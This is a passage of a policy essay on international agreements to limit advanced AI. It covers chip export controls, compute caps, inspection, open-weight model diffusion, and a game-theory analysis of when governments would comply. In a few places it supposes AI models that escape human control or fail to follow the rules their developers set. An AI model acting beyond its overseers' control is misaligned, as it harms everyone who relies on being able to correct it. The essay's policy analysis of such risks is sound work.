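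The pace of AI progress gives some idea of how short the delay would have to be. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours the tasks take skilled humans. On the paper's largely software tasks, that length doubles about every 3.6 months. At this rate, it would grow almost fourfold in seven months, about twelvefold in thirteen, and roughly 26-fold in 17, the length of Iran's gap in inspections.

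The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked an earlier METR analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, although the task lengths were much less certain. But the trend comes from rich companies with very large data centres, and a hidden project would probably progress more slowly.

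However, a hidden project might need few people. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. If AI agents do most of the work, fewer people could defect and expose the project, as a Taiwanese nuclear scientist did in 1988.

A state might also get a forbidden ability by downloading a model instead of training one, if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up how long ago a closed commercial model first reached the score of the best downloadable one. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days for the leading downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the leading American one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026),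 using a different measure, put the lag at about 4.4 months. Companies may reach these scores earlier with models they keep private, so the true lag could be longer.

If a dangerous ability appeared in a commercial model, governments might therefore have only a few months before anyone could download a model with a similar ability, and nobody can recall a downloaded model. The US government debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Models could also spread through theft. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is the level likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

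### Who would punish the United States or China?

Detecting cheating quickly achieves little if no state is willing to punish it. Under the American chip controls, the United States hasn't promised to limit its own training, so there is no American commitment to enforce. Under Belfield's agreement, the Netherlands and Taiwan could respond to American cheating by no longer supplying American chip companies, but Taiwan might be unwilling because it relies on the United States for its defence.

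Under the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues, each great power would comply mainly for fear that the other would resume the race. This is reciprocity, which works better in a bilateral cap than in a treaty among many states. Military strikes, the last resort in their draft agreement, would mean attacking a state that, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons.

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could rely less on outside punishment by building AI agents that obey orders unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. If this worked and other states could verify it, a government could commit itself in advance even if nobody could punish it. But other states would also have to know that it kept no agents in reserve that would ignore the treaty. The proposal also assumes that developers can make agents reliably follow a text, and doubt that they can is one reason to want a safety agreement.

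### Jobs that only a willing government does well

Some tasks depend on officials who want the agreement to succeed. Stopping re-export is the most obvious one, because American agents cannot search every warehouse in Southeast Asia. A government that merely fears Washington can seize a few shipments for show and let the rest through. Inspectors also need hosts who answer questions and keep records, as the years of delay in South Korea and Iran showed.

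A neighbouring government may be the first to hear that a state is recruiting chip engineers or buying unusual amounts of electricity, but reporting this could start a diplomatic quarrel. Even EU members, which share a court and a parliament, are reluctant to accuse one another.

Finally, an agreement based on supply depends on other states not financing rival suppliers. A rich government that the agreement excludes could invest in Chinese chip factories or place large orders with them. It would break no promise, and every order would slightly weaken the next threat to withhold chips.

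The number of governments involved may be manageable. Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have data centres that offer AI chips. Private data centres and smuggling routes would add more countries. But according to the same paper, the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in large clusters, and China has about 15 percent. An agreement that binds everyone except those two would cover about a tenth of that computing power.

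Resentment could do more harm to a compute agreement than it has done to the NPT, where resentful members still obey the ban but refuse additional measures. Most states could not train a forbidden model anyway, so a compute agreement needs their help with inspection and trade, which is the kind of help that resentful members withhold.

These states would ask whether the leading powers believe their own warnings. When governments met in Britain in 2023 to discuss AI risks, Elon Musk posted a cartoon in which animals apparently representing Britain, the EU, the United States and China each declare that AI could be catastrophic, then add, "I cannot wait to develop it first" (quoted in Guernsey Press, 2023). The suspicion has lasted, and Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) accepts that people should take a warning from Anthropic seriously but rejects using it as cover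 for entrenching American companies or escalating rivalry with Beijing.

Belfield's wider plan would invite the same suspicion. Besides the chip agreement, it includes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models under heavy security. Belfield argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large companies or to one country. That may well be true, but an excluded state would see the countries that wrote the rules building models that the rules deny to everyone else. By Franck's test of coherence, an exception for any project that passes a published safety test would be easier to defend than one for the United States and its allies.

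### When a dangerous model threatens its own builder

A safety agreement may have one advantage over the NPT. A country that builds a bomb doesn't normally expect it to destroy its own cities, but a government might expect that of an AI model nobody can control.

If both governments in the earlier prisoner's dilemma believe that a forbidden model would bring everyone an expected loss of 4, whoever built it, the same payoffs minus that loss form what game theorists call an assurance game. The expected loss would be 4 if, for example, the model had a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that does 40 units of harm.

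| What happens | A government's payoff without the danger | Its payoff if a forbidden model endangers everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It builds alone | 5 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | −4 |
| Both build | 1 | −3 |

If the other side holds back, a government now does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 3 instead of 1. If the other side builds, the danger exists anyway, and the government loses slightly less by also building. Each government therefore wants to comply as long as it expects the other to.

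With these numbers, a government should comply if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other side will. For any expected loss D greater than 2, the required chance is 1/(D − 1), so governments that fear AI more need less trust in one another. If D is below 2, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Inspectors in an assurance game mainly reassure governments that already want to comply, much as tax enforcement reassures Levi's willing taxpayers.

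Both governments must share this belief. If one thinks the danger is exaggerated, it builds regardless of what the other does. The other expects this and builds too, despite its fear. A government may also think a rival's model would be dangerous but its own would be safe. Its gain from building alone then returns to 5, and both sides are back in a prisoner's dilemma with more to lose.

The belief also has to be tied to a specific limit, because a government can agree that superintelligence would be fatal and still regard the next model, slightly better than the last, as safe.

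It also matters whether a second project would add as much danger as the first. If it did, each government would get −7 when both built, and would do better to hold back even if the other cheated. A frightened government's threat to rejoin the race would then not be credible, and a bolder rival could exploit that.

### What governments have said about the danger

Some officials appear to believe in the danger. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI that could build its own successors was bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a Manchester Compact. Under it, people would be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in. Developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent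 experts would check their work, and governments would keep AI from bad actors.

Burnham had evidence from government specialists. In a letter quoted by Faisal, the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

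The announcement includes no penalties and no limits on compute. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home. Britain has therefore shown concern without yet giving up much. A government that slowed down its own leading company would give stronger evidence that its concern is sincere. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the plan needs the United States and China.

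Chinese statements show some concern about AI but little fear of China's own models. At the 2023 summit, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, called there for making AI available to the public "on open source terms", the South China Morning Post reported. This would be hard to combine with a cap, because inspectors can't supervise a model that anyone may download. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Both governments could make that promise without giving up any models, so it is little evidence of how they would treat a promise that required them to.

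In March 2026, Chatham House concluded that the United States and China put national advantage before cooperation, which helps make coordination "close to impossible". It advised governments to prepare to act together after an AI crisis. A crisis might well create the shared belief that an assurance game requires. But if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, the crisis would have to be a smaller accident that came early enough.

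Governments of poorer countries may worry more about being excluded from advanced AI than about its dangers. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that downloadable models are one of the few routes to independent AI for countries without advanced chips, and that restricting them would deepen dependence on foreign companies. This is one official's argument, not Brazil's policy, though it resembles Brazil's complaints about the NPT. Governments with this worry can still believe that advanced AI is dangerous. Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges its risks.

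### Denial first or consent first

The best argument for denial without consent is speed. A few supplier countries can restrict chips immediately, whereas Belfield thinks international AI institutions may take years or decades to build. If AI progress continued at METR's estimated pace, models would be able to complete tasks about a hundred times as long after two years of negotiation. Denial also works against a government that would sign an agreement and then cheat, and it doesn't require anyone else to share the suppliers' fears. The nuclear record offers some support, since Miller found that the threat of American sanctions kept dependent states from starting weapons programmes.

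The record for chips is less encouraging. Four years after the American controls began, a Chinese model trails the best American one by about three months on Raschka's measure. Defenders of the controls can reply that China still lacks enough chips to run its models on the same scale. They can also reply that the gap would be smaller without the controls, though nobody can observe what would have happened in that case.

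Advocates of seeking consent first can argue that denying China chips makes a later agreement harder to reach. Denial gives China a reason to make its own chips, and once it has enough, an offer of American ones will do little to persuade it. It also encourages other governments to think that safety is a pretext, which weakens the shared belief that could make compliance attractive. Gomes adds that restriction without an alternative drives users to smugglers and foreign providers that nobody audits. Subsidised access to monitored cloud services would probably keep more of these users visible.

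The nuclear precedent also partly supports this order. The NPT came into force before Congress passed most of the sanctions laws, and membership later made violators easier to identify and punish. But the treaty's negotiators dealt with a technology that changed slowly. A text that every government can accept quickly may also be shallow, as the Manchester Compact looks so far.

Suppliers could combine pressure with an incentive by keeping their controls while offering chips to any state that accepts inspection. Iran limited enrichment when it faced pressure and also had a believable prospect of relief, and the same probably applies to chips. The offer would be most useful with importers such as the Gulf states. China would have less reason to accept inspectors while American data centres remained closed to inspection.

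### What each design would need

Supplier denial relies mainly on enforcement against companies and transit countries, with managerial help for the transit countries' customs services. Governments outside the dispute must at least tolerate it. It would break down if China could make enough chips of its own, or if transit countries stopped looking for smuggled ones. Even if it worked perfectly, it would not prevent an accident at an American company.

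Conditional access could rely more on management, because most members would want chips and have little reason to cheat. Belfield's agency would promote research and share benefits as well as check safeguards. To keep the support of states that are not American allies, it would need published criteria that any state could meet. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that promises to share the benefits of AI may be hard to enforce, because leading states could stop sharing once they no longer needed anyone's cooperation. The agreement would then lose its main reward. It would also fail against a state that already had enough chips.

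The cap depends on belief more than the other two designs do. Outside powers couldn't reliably punish the United States or China, so both governments would have to believe that a forbidden model endangered them too, and inspectors would have to reassure each of them quickly. Management could handle the register and the approved uses, and enforcement could restrain smaller states, which would find the limits easier to accept if the United States and China also observed them. But one new leader in Washington or Beijing who thought the danger exaggerated could turn the assurance game back into a race.
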